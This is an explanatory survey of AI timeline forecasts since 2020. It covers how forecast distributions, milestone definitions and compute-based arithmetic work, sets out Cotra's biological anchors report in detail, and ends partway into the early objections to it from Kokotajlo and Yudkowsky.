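# AI timeline forecasts since 2020 and the record of compute-based arguments

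## What a timeline forecast says and how compute enters it

An AI timeline forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or influence on the world. Such forecasts predate today's AI systems. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to match people by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg both predicted the late 2020s. All three estimated how much computing the human brain does, then worked out when a computer would do as much. The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes its own forecasts, gives this history in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report, which gave a median near 2050, is a far more elaborate version of the same idea, and much of the later debate about dates builds on it or argues against it.

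### The date and the distribution behind it

A forecaster who is unsure of the date spreads probability over many dates. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 10% chance that an AI able to take over all the coding at a leading AI company would arrive by the middle of 2027, a 50% chance by the middle of 2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. People usually repeat the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, but this leaves out how widely the forecast is spread. Lifland's 10% date is five years before his median, and his 90% date is more than fifty years after it. This lopsidedness is normal because the event cannot happen in the past but can always take longer.

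In a distribution with a long late tail, the most likely year (the mode) usually comes before the median. *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, is a scenario of very fast progress. Its authors considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. Several newspapers later compared 2027 with newer figures of a different kind, which made the authors' change of mind look bigger than it was. Daniel Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. The group replied with the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), which lists the mode, the median and the date a model produces when every input is set to its own median. With several uncertain inputs, that last date can differ noticeably from the median of the model's simulations.

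### Which event

Forecasters also predict dates for different events. Cotra forecast transformative AI. The largest surveys of AI researchers, most recently the one in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), use two other events, and the AI Futures Project has its own sequence of milestones.

| Event | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Transformative AI (TAI) | AI affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did |
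| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks; definitions vary |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Machines without human help could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Full automation of labor | Machines could do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than its coding AI |
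| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI equals or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work |

These milestones differ in kind. Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world, so its arrival depends on factories, laws and customers. HLMI is defined by what machines could do if somebody built them, and Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. An Automated Coder could exist while most of the economy is little changed.

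Suppose Ruth and Omar make the same forecasts about AI. Both expect it to take over coding at the leading companies in 2028, to beat experts at all desk work in 2031, to have transformed the economy by 2038, and, with good cheap robots, to be able to do every job by 2045. When a journalist asks Ruth about AGI, she answers 2031. When a survey asks Omar about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), he answers 2045. Their answers are fourteen years apart because they refer to different milestones, even though Ruth and Omar agree on when each milestone will be reached.

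Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023, asking some about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task, and others about full automation of labor, meaning machines that can do every occupation. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task ought to be able to do every occupation. Yet the 2016 and 2022 surveys also found gaps of more than sixty years, and Grace and colleagues do not know why. Only the HLMI question asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The full-automation question followed a series about particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher), and thinking about particular jobs may make full automation feel further off.

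The form in which respondents answer also affects the forecast. Half of them named the years by which they thought high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The rest gave a probability for each of several fixed years. The first group's forecast reached 50% in 17 years and the second group's in 34. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so the published figure weights them equally.

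Forecasts can also be conditional. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) states that its dates hold only if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Someone who expects a treaty to impose a long pause could accept all of its numbers and still expect the actual event to happen later.

### Models, judgements and crowds

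A forecast date may come from a model, one person's judgment, or an average of many people's judgments. A model's output follows entirely from its assumptions, which makes it easy to inspect but sometimes very sensitive to them. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compares an 8-parameter model with the AI Futures Project's 33-parameter model. In the larger model, changing the single parameter that governs how fast the trend in task length accelerates could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

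People who build models rarely adopt the output unchanged as their own forecast. With Lifland's chosen parameters, the AI Futures Project model of December 2025 put the median for an Automated Coder late in 2030. His overall judgement was mid-2032, mostly because he expected the model to contain mistakes he had not found, and partly because training data might run short. He had made the same kind of correction to the group's previous model and was glad he did. Kokotajlo's intuition leaned earlier, putting the milestone at most five years away, but he largely went with the model. Such judgements can draw on everything the forecaster knows, but outsiders cannot check how the forecaster weighed each consideration.

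Surveys and forecasting websites such as Metaculus combine many judgements, and the method of combining them affects the result. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each respondent's three answers and then averaged the curves, so "2047" is the year in which the average curve crosses 50%, not necessarily the year a typical respondent believes in. They also caution that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Combining judgements reduces the effect of unusual individual answers, but it can't correct the problem when half the respondents interpret a question differently from the other half.

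### From compute to a date

Developers train a modern AI model by having it make an enormous number of attempts or predictions. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to improve its answers. This process consists of arithmetic operations, each called a FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of operations over the whole run. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in computing, estimates that training Google's 2022 language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

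In its 2022 guide to Cotra's report, Epoch AI gives several reasons for basing a forecast on compute. Many of the methods behind deep learning's successes had been around for decades and became competitive only when researchers had more compute to run them on. Performance also rises fairly regularly with scale, and compute, unlike ideas, can be measured in a defined unit.

Forecasting the date then requires two estimates. The first is the training requirement, which is the amount of compute needed to train the system with the algorithms of a stated year. The second is when somebody will be able to afford that much compute. *Forecasting transformative AI* (Karnofsky, 2021) describes the forecast date as the point at which the amount AI laboratories can spend reaches the cost of the training run.

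Three trends close the gap. Companies spend more on their largest runs, and better hardware provides more FLOP per dollar. Each year, better methods and data also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, a trend called algorithmic progress. Forecasters account for this with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If algorithms have become ten times as efficient since then, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 10²⁷ effective FLOP.

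Now let effective compute grow by a constant factor every year. After *t* years it equals today's amount times that factor to the power *t*. Setting this equal to the requirement and taking logarithms gives the waiting time:

**years to wait = log₁₀(requirement ÷ compute available now) ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth factor)**

The numerator is the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) remaining, and the denominator is the number covered in a year.

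In an example with made-up numbers, a forecaster believes that AGI would take 10³⁰ FLOP with today's algorithms, and the largest training run today uses 10²⁶. Each year, spending on the largest run doubles, a dollar buys 1.25 times as much compute, and algorithms need a quarter as much compute for the same result. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 2 × 1.25 × 4 = 10 a year and reaches 10³⁰ FLOP in four years. If algorithms improve only twofold a year, the growth factor is 5 and the wait is 5.7 years. If spending also stops growing, the factor is 2.5 and the wait is about ten years.

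How fast compute grows also determines how far an error in the estimated compute requirement shifts the forecast date. A thousandfold error shifts the date by three years if compute grows tenfold a year, and by about ten years if it doubles every year. Two people who disagree widely about how much compute AGI requires can therefore forecast similar dates, provided that growth is fast and lasts.

Tenfold annual growth in compute may not last, because chips, electricity and investors' money are all limited. This is one reason published forecasts have long late tails. Suppose a forecaster is unsure how much compute is required, and gives a 10% chance that 10²⁷ FLOP is enough, 50% for 10³⁰ and 90% for 10³⁶. If compute starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and grows tenfold every year, it reaches those levels in one, four and ten years. If growth slows to a doubling a year after the fifth year, the first two waits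 stay the same and the third becomes nearly 22 years.

The same formula can be applied to any growing quantity. The AI Futures Project once applied it to the annual revenue of the leading AI companies, which started at about $20 billion and grew 4.1-fold a year, to estimate when it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy. That is an increase of 3.7 orders of magnitude at 0.61 a year, which takes six years and gives a date of the end of 2031. The group called the exercise somewhat silly, because every earlier fast-growing industry has levelled off, but still gave it a little weight.

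Compute-based forecasts have different weak points. The compute requirement is by far the hardest number to estimate. Cotra derived it from biology. The AI Futures Project now derives it from trends in what AI systems can do, so compute remains in the calculation even without the comparison to the brain. The method also assumes that whoever can pay for the compute can build the system, but Karnofsky points out that developers also need researchers, experiments, and some way of giving a model huge numbers of tries at the tasks that matter. If AI begins to speed up AI research, the growth factor stops being constant.

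Effective compute is also an uncertain quantity, because it depends on how capability is measured. To call an algorithm "ten times as efficient", one has to know that two models are equally capable. Lifland and colleagues made this point in August 2026, and added that treating training compute as one number that determines capability seems "increasingly fraught". Their website now shows progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, but in their model the index is still a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute.

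### How a good forecaster changes her mind

Forecasts change as evidence comes in. A forecaster who is sure that next year she will give AGI by 2035 a 70% chance, and who trusts her future judgment, should give it 70% today. More generally, her probability now should equal the average of the probabilities she may hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. Otherwise, she would be ignoring something she already knows. Suppose she now gives AGI by 2035 a 50% chance. She thinks there is a 60% chance that next year's models will impress her, which would raise her forecast to 60%, and a 40% chance that they will disappoint her, which would lower it to 35%. The average is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 35 = 50, which matches her current forecast.

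A forecaster should expect her revisions to average zero, but she can sometimes predict their direction. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. Their confidence will almost certainly rise slightly, but there is a small chance it will fall a lot. Because revisions should average zero, the chance that a probability will ever grow to *x* times its present size is at most 1 in *x*. Anyone who puts 5% on AGI by 2030 should therefore think there is at most a 50% chance that their estimate will ever reach 10%.

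Strictly, the rule covers probabilities, not median dates, which can drift even when the forecaster has made no mistake. Pruss (2023) retells a puzzle of Alan Hájek's about a cable repairman who will come at some time between 8 in the morning and 4 in the afternoon. At the start, morning and afternoon are equally likely. Yet there is bound to be a moment after 8 when he has not come, and the afternoon is then more likely because part of the morning has passed. At any fixed hour, though, the expected probability of an afternoon visit is still one half. If all times are equally likely, there is a one-in-four chance that he has come by 10 o'clock, which rules out the afternoon. Otherwise the probability of the afternoon rises to two thirds, and three quarters of two thirds is one half. AGI forecasts behave the same way. Someone who spreads the date evenly over the next twenty years has a median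 ten years away. After four years without AGI, her median is two years later than it was, though she has learned only that AGI has not arrived yet.

If a forecaster's dates move the same way five times running, that is some evidence that she updates too slowly, treating each new result as a small surprise when the trend was already visible. Carlsmith treats a steady drift away from one's own expectations as a warning sign, and thinks he made this mistake himself about AI risk. But a single run is weak evidence, because a perfectly rational forecaster's probability can rise from 50% to 100% in ten equal steps if at each step there was a small chance that it would fall to zero. She would see the full rise half the time.

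Forecasters who start from reasonable but wrong beliefs can also make long streaks of errors in the same direction. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *Learning About the Long Run*, simulated forecasters of American interest rates who revised their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. The simulated forecasters began with plausible ideas from the early postwar years and had to learn how the economy worked from the data. Their errors ran in the same direction for decades, much like those of real professionals, because quarterly ups and downs carry little information about a slow trend. In another experiment, the economists set the true values themselves, and the forecasters were still far from them after seventy simulated years. The streaks disappeared when initial beliefs were centred on the right values. Learning is much quicker where the data repeat a regular pattern, so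 a forecaster who blames a streak of errors on slow learning has to show that this explanation fits the case.

A proper test needs many forecasts. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) compares how much a person's beliefs move with how much uncertainty the movement removes. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in probability, and uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*). For a rational forecaster, movement and the reduction in uncertainty are equal on average. The ten-step climb from 50% to 100% has a movement of 0.025, only a tenth of the 0.25 of uncertainty it removes. If this happens on question after question, the forecaster is updating too slowly. Forecasters who all revise their AGI timelines after the same model release do not supply many independent questions, and AGI, if it comes, will resolve their forecasts only once.

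## 2020: the biological anchors report and its median near 2050

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of advanced AI, put the chance of transformative AI (TAI) within twenty years at 10% or more. The foundation made grants on that assumption without a detailed argument for it. Cotra, who worked there, tried to supply one in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She told Daniel Filan in a May 2021 interview that if she had found no plausible route to TAI within thirty years, the foundation would have turned to slower investments such as working with high-school students.

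The draft is more than 200 pages long. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the September 2020 post announcing it, Ajeya Cotra called the estimates "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share the charts without context. Many people in AI safety adopted the draft's conclusions anyway. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, describes it as the landmark forecast of the early 2020s, but one whose central date no longer seems plausible.

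In the interview with Filan, Cotra said she thought older forecasts based on the brain's processing power, such as Kurzweil's, gave dates that were too early because someone with a computer as powerful as a brain still has to find the program to run on it. Developers find that program by training, so she estimated how much computation the training would take.

She forecast a specific version of TAI, a single trained model that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast once many copies of it were at work. Output would then double every two and a half years instead of every 25. She first estimated the compute needed to train such a model with 2020 algorithms, and then the year in which somebody could afford that compute.

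### From the brain to a model

Her colleague Joe Carlsmith, who also wrote the essay on predictable updating, gave a central estimate in a separate 2020 report that the brain does about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. He based it on the number of synapses, the connections between nerve cells. A human brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ of them, each passes on a signal about once a second, and imitating one signal on a computer takes perhaps one to ten FLOP. The brain has about a thousand times fewer nerve cells than synapses, so activity inside the cells would make up most of the total only if it were extremely complicated.

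Carlsmith considered ways the brain might do more computation than this simple count includes, and found most of them unconvincing. Anyone who thinks the brain is too mysterious for such a count will want a higher figure, and Cotra told Filan that the estimate was uncertain by a couple of orders of magnitude. She also called it the most important number in her model, because every anchor depends on it in some way.

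Cotra then multiplied the estimate of the brain's computation by ten. A transformative model could be somewhat less capable than a person, which might reduce the computation it needs by one order of magnitude. But human-made devices usually perform worse than their natural counterparts. Cameras are bulkier than eyes and capture less detail. Solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves but cost far more to make. She guessed that machine learning in 2020 was a couple of orders of magnitude behind nature, which left a net increase of about one order of magnitude.

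The result is 10¹⁶ FLOP per *subjective second*, the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in a second. The unit is needed because a model can run faster than a person. Epoch AI's guide explains that people read three or four words a second, so a language model that processes 3,000 to 4,000 words a second goes through about a thousand subjective seconds in each real second.

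Cotra also needed to estimate the number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts, because larger networks need more data. Typical networks did 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they produced an output. To match human speech, reading and reaction times, a model would need to produce between one output every ten seconds and ten outputs a second. She chose about 30 FLOP per parameter per subjective second, which gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

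### Effective horizon length

The report's largest uncertainty is in the remaining quantity, the amount of experience such a model needs. That amount depends on the *effective horizon length*, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. A language model gets feedback after each word it predicts, while a StarCraft program may play for ten minutes before it gets feedback on whether it won. In evolution, the feedback is whether an animal reproduced, which takes years. Effective horizon length is unrelated to METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks that a finished model can do.

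Cotra combined these quantities in one formula:

**training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α**

*F* is the FLOP per subjective second, *H* is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, *P* is the number of parameters, and *K* × *P*^α is the number of data points. She took *K* to be about 1,700 and α to be about 0.8, based on theory and the behavior of existing networks. A model with twice as many parameters therefore needs about 1.7 times as many data points.

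Now suppose that one data point takes a subjective year, or 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds. With 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, *P*^0.8 is about 3.8 × 10¹¹, and multiplying by 1,700 gives 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points. Training then takes

10¹⁶ × 3.2 × 10⁷ × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP.

Cotra's median for long horizons is about 10³⁸. The same calculation agrees less closely with her medians for shorter horizons, overshooting them by factors of about 7 and 20. Her medians come from a simulation that draws the inputs from wide ranges, so they need not equal the product of the inputs' middle values.

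Cotra considered every horizon from one second to several years plausible and split the range into three anchors, somewhat arbitrarily by her own account. The short-horizon anchor covers one second to about 17 minutes and has a median requirement of 10³¹ FLOP. The medium-horizon anchor continues to about twelve days, with a median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, and the long-horizon anchor extends to 32 years. Each step multiplies the horizon by about a thousand, and the requirement rises by roughly as much.

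Her case for long horizons starts from how slowly AI systems learn. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had gone through the equivalent of 3,000 years of reading and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job that involves language. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, had practiced for 400,000 subjective years to reach a level that people reach in a few. A model that transforms the economy would have to learn new jobs or fields of research about as quickly as people do. The standard training method had not become dramatically more efficient in decades of use. She therefore expected developers to use this slow method to search for a model that itself learns quickly, an approach called *meta-learning*. Evolution did something similar when it produced animals that learn quickly, and each of its trials lasted a generation, typically months or years.

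This could also explain why meta-learning had achieved so little by 2020. Cotra guessed that a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does would need to be between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. She also guessed that each trial would last an hour. The formula then gives 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for training, which costs $200 million at 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Nobody would pay that much for a model that learns video games, so the lack of impressive results did not show that the method would fail at a larger scale.

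There were also good reasons to expect shorter horizons. People can judge a single step without waiting for the final outcome. A model can copy experts, or learn short steps of reasoning and combine them into a long argument. Some skills carry over to larger problems, so a model that has learned the rules of arithmetic on small numbers may be able to add much larger ones. OpenAI's Dota program beat strong players in matches of about 20 minutes, although it was trained with a horizon of only about two minutes, because its excellent reflexes and tactics made up for mediocre strategy. Much valuable work, such as answering customers' calls or completing a programmer's line of code, also consists of short tasks.

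Most real training would mix short and long trials, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. Cotra considered trials of one second, ten seconds and so on, up to 32 years. If 80% of the data can go to the shortest trials, 80% of what remains to the next shortest, and so on, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If the share at each step is only 20%, the average is 4.4 years. She began the project inclined to think that long trials would account for most of the training compute and ended it unsure. Differing intuitions about this were an important source of disagreement over the date among the people she talked to.

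### The lifetime, genome and evolution anchors

The other anchors take different routes to a number. The lifetime anchor starts from the computation that one brain does while growing up. Cotra allowed about a billion seconds, or 32 years, for a person to reach full productivity:

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is only ten times what it took to train AlphaStar. She raised it a thousandfold, to 10²⁷, partly because existing systems needed so much more experience than people. GPT-3 was trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar had played for 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also start with knowledge that an untrained network lacks, such as a sense of what faces look like. Comparisons between technology and nature also supported a higher figure, since people's products tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture as natural counterparts.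 She admitted the exact factor was somewhat arbitrary.

Cotra also adjusted for the fact that nobody had yet built TAI. AlphaStar's training run of about 10²³ FLOP cost around $1 million, and many companies could have spent far more if they had expected a transformative result. Cotra therefore ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP, applied a discount that shrank between 10²³ and 10²⁷, and left larger requirements unchanged. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and barely changed the other anchors. The lifetime anchor's median rose to about 10²⁸ FLOP.

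She still thought the lifetime anchor unlikely. It would be right if a model far smaller than the brain were enough, or if researchers soon found a way to train a large model on far less data than the trend implied, but she saw no good evidence for either. The anchor also implied that AI was about to go from adding hundreds of billions of dollars a year to the economy to adding hundreds of trillions, with almost nothing in between, and that investors had failed to notice.

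The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second but uses a much smaller parameter count. Evolution selected genomes, which contain instructions for growing a brain, rather than individual brain connections. A genome holds about 750 megabytes, so Cotra set the number of parameters at about 7.5 × 10⁸, one for each byte. With a horizon of one to 32 years, she got a median of 3 × 10³³ FLOP.

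She doubted that researchers could design such a network soon. Each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations at every step instead of the usual 1 to 100, and nobody knew whether standard training would work on such a network. She preferred to treat the genome's size as a hint of how much a normal network would have to learn from long trials, with short trials covering the rest. But if the genome's size determines the cost of learning to learn, the fast video-game learner should have cost a little over $2 million to train, and somebody would probably have made one already.

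For the evolution anchor she added up the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons, about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. Most of those animals were tiny. She took a nematode, a small worm whose nervous system does perhaps 10⁴ FLOP per second, as the typical ancestor, and assumed 10²¹ of them alive at any time:

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

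By the same method, the seven billion people alive in 2020 together performed about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second, slightly less than the worms, which are much smaller but far more numerous.

Cotra had spent the least time on this anchor. Human designers could probably lower the requirement by using smaller populations and clearer tests of ability than evolution did, but simulating the earliest animals properly might mean simulating their DNA, which would raise it. She left the estimate unadjusted, calling this an "easy fudge" to make up for what she had left out.

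### The weights

Cotra set the weights partly by starting with the evolution anchor, the highest of the six, and working down. She thought it 90% likely that this much compute, or less, would be enough. Evolution needed hundreds of millions of years to produce good vision and movement, and AI systems had already made substantial progress on both with a tiny fraction of the computation evolution used. The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six anchors are too low. She thought 25% would also be defensible, but could not see how someone would argue for 50%.

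She put an 80% chance on the long-horizon amount of compute or less being enough, and gave the evolution anchor 10%. Long horizons were her "naive" default because that anchor makes ordinary or slightly cautious assumptions and allows for no shortcuts, but she thought shortcuts quite likely. She gave medium horizons the largest weight, 30%, because it seemed easier to shorten a horizon from months to hours or days than to minutes. The lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors together got 35%.

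| Anchor | Median FLOP, 2020 algorithms | Weight | Requirement halves every | Median FLOP by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 years | 10²⁶ |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 3 years | 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3 years | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2 years | 3 × 10³¹ |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2 years | 10³⁴ |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 years | 10³⁶ |
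| All too low | no estimate | 10% | – | – |

These weights come from the report itself. Epoch AI's guide mistakenly swaps the weights of two anchors, listing 15% for short horizons and 20% for long ones.

The combined estimate covers about 22 orders of magnitude. Cotra told Filan that the weights were the most subjective part of the exercise. She said that giving all the anchors equal weight hardly moved the median date, and neither did keeping only the three neural-network anchors. Equal weights did substantially change the probabilities for the first five or ten years, as one would expect, because those depend almost entirely on the weight given to the anchors that require the least compute. She had more confidence in the median than in the near-term probabilities, although the foundation most wanted to know about the near term.

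### What developers could afford

She expected companies to scale up their training runs quickly until 2025, when the most expensive one would cost about $1 billion. After that, spending would double every two years until it reached 1% of the gross domestic product (GDP) of the world's largest economy, and then grow with that economy at 3% a year. According to Epoch AI, she based the 1% cap on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

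She also expected the price of compute to halve every two and a half years. A dollar bought roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, so it would buy about 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025. Improvement would level off after about six more orders of magnitude, near 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar.

For the third trend, algorithmic progress, she relied mainly on *AI and Efficiency*, a study of image-recognition programs. It found that the compute needed to match a leading program from 2012 had fallen 44-fold by the end of the decade, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower rates, as the table shows, and capped the total gain at two to five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor. Researchers later measured much faster progress in language models.

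At first, the three trends together multiply effective compute by about 2.6 a year for an anchor whose requirement halves every two years:

2^(1/2) × 2^(1/2.5) × 2^(1/2) ≈ 2.6.

That covers about 0.42 orders of magnitude a year. If the largest economy produces about $20 trillion in 2025, roughly the size of the American economy when she wrote, spending reaches its cap in the early 2040s. After that, affordable compute grows only about 1.4-fold a year and gains from algorithms are also running out, so the forecast has a long late tail.

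### How the parts combine

For each year, the model works out how much compute somebody can afford and then asks, anchor by anchor, how likely it is that this would be enough. It multiplies each answer by the anchor's weight and adds up the results:

**P(TAI affordable by year *t*) = sum over anchors of [weight × P(requirement in year *t* ≤ compute affordable in year *t*)]**

A simplified version of the model uses round numbers. It assumes the $20 trillion economy and lets prices and algorithms improve at a steady rate until they reach their limits. The probabilities in the last column come from the full model, as Epoch AI gives them.

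| Year | FLOP per dollar | Largest budget | Affordable FLOP | Anchors with a median within reach | Probability of TAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | $5.7 billion | 9 × 10²⁷ | Lifetime | about 8% |
| 2050 | 4 × 10²⁰ | $420 billion | 1.7 × 10³² | Lifetime, short, genome, medium | about 47% |
| 2100 | 10²⁴ | $1.8 trillion | 1.8 × 10³⁶ | All six | about 78% |

The lifetime anchor, which has a weight of 5%, is the only one whose median is affordable in 2030. It contributes less than 5 percentage points to the 8% probability for that year, because part of its range is still unaffordable then. The rest comes from the low ends of the other anchors' ranges, especially that of the short-horizon anchor, which has a weight of 20%.

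By 2050, the anchors whose median compute requirements are affordable have a combined weight of 65%. The probability is only 47% because each anchor covers many orders of magnitude, and a substantial part of that 65% still lies above what anyone can pay. The low ends of the long-horizon and evolution anchors offset a little of this. Most of the increase in probability between 2030 and 2050 comes from the short- and medium-horizon anchors, which hold half the total weight.

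By 2100, even the evolution anchor's median compute requirement is affordable. The probability of TAI by then still cannot exceed 90%, because the model gives a 10% chance that all the anchors are too low and assumes that TAI will not arrive this century in that case. The probability is only 78% because the highest compute requirements under the other anchors are still unaffordable. The model therefore reaches 90% only after 2100, at a date it does not specify.

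The probability passes 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052. Cotra gave her own median as 2050, a round number, to avoid suggesting too much precision. For 2036, the year implied by Karnofsky's original statement, her best guess was 18%, above the 10% that the foundation had been assuming. She also ran the model with deliberately cautious and deliberately aggressive inputs. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists the results for 2036 as 2% and 45%, respectively. Someone who accepted the whole framework could therefore consider TAI by 2036 very unlikely or almost as likely as not.

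### Where Cotra expected the model to err

Cotra thought that the model's probabilities were probably too high for early dates and too low for late ones.

An early date leaves little time to deal with obstacles other than cost. Developers might lack data, or the simulated environments in which a model could practice long tasks. Governments might interfere. Training might also take too long, since each round of learning can't start until the previous one has finished. Cotra thought developers could avoid this delay for short and medium horizons by running many trials in parallel. She was much less sure about the longest horizons and the evolution anchor, but told Filan she had not looked into the problem closely because it mostly affected late dates.

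On the other hand, Cotra thought that over several decades researchers would probably find routes to TAI other than training one enormous model with improved versions of 2020 methods. A collection of specialized models, perhaps with some conventional programming, might transform the economy before any single model could. She also expected the tricks for shortening horizons to take years to develop, which made a horizon of a few minutes more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020. Her model kept the weights on the anchors fixed, though she wrote that a more accurate one would shift weight towards the short-horizon anchor over time.

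For these reasons, her own distribution was somewhat wider than the model's, but she thought the uncertainty inside the model was larger than the uncertainty from anything she had left out. She told Filan that nearly all the objections she had heard by May 2021 concerned the weights on the anchors. Some people thought the lifetime anchor would prove right, and others thought nothing would work with much less computation than evolution used.

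## 2020 to early 2022: the first objections and the replies

People still disagreed about how to weight Cotra's anchors, but by the end of 2021 some critics were rejecting the comparison with biology altogether. Much of the debate took place in blog posts and their comments. In February 2022, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gathered the main arguments on both sides in *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022).

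### Twelve more orders of magnitude

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, thought Cotra had put too little weight on low compute requirements. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (Kokotajlo, 2021), where an OOM is an order of magnitude, he reversed her question by asking what people could build with a fixed, enormous amount of compute. He imagined that computers had become a trillion times faster in 2016. GPT-3 and AlphaStar each took about 10²³ FLOP to train, so their developers could have used 10³⁵ FLOP instead. He then asked how likely it was that somebody would have built TAI by the end of 2020.

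The answer goes straight into Cotra's model, because it is also the probability that 10³⁵ FLOP is enough with 2020 algorithms. Her distribution put that at about 50%. Kokotajlo put it at 90%, and would have said 99% if he had ignored other people's disagreement and the chance that he had overlooked something. He imagined five projects:

- A version of AlphaStar the size of a human brain practises each of the 30,000 games in the Steam online store for as long as AlphaStar practised StarCraft. This takes about 10³⁴ FLOP.
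- A language model with 10¹⁷ parameters learns from the world's text, audio and video. Developers organise copies of it into bureaucracies that divide up tasks, and breed the best bureaucracies for 50,000 generations.
- Animals evolve in a simulated world. Cotra's estimate for all of evolution was 10⁴¹ FLOP, so this project has to be a million times more efficient. It starts with large-brained land animals and gives them food for solving puzzles.
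- Engineers spend a million times more compute on simulating their designs, and try 1,000 variations in each of 1,000 generations.
- Researchers simulate a human brain nerve cell by nerve cell, at 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. A simulated year costs roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, so they can try 100,000 variations in each of 100,000 generations.

Someone who answers 80% instead of 50% but otherwise agrees with Cotra gets a median near 2040, about ten years earlier. This made the question useful even to people who had no opinion about genomes or horizon lengths.

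The five projects are not equally well supported. For the language model, Kokotajlo could extend a measured trend, which predicted nearly optimal text prediction at 10,000 times GPT-3's parameters and training time. Nobody had a comparable trend for simulated brains, so the huge number of trials gives little idea of what they would produce. If models had stopped improving after one or two more orders of magnitude of training compute, 90% would have been hard to defend. Continued improvement favours Kokotajlo, but only gradually. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which covers a little over two of the twelve orders of magnitude.

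### Moravec's forecast and the 20-watt brain

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the discussion site LessWrong and was among the first people to work on AI safety, objected to the whole method. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), an essay written as a dialogue, he argues with imaginary versions of earlier forecasters and Open Philanthropy.

He begins with Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec estimated that a brain does about 10¹³ operations a second, extrapolating from the retina, the part of the brain whose computations scientists understood best. He expected the best supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010. They did so in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

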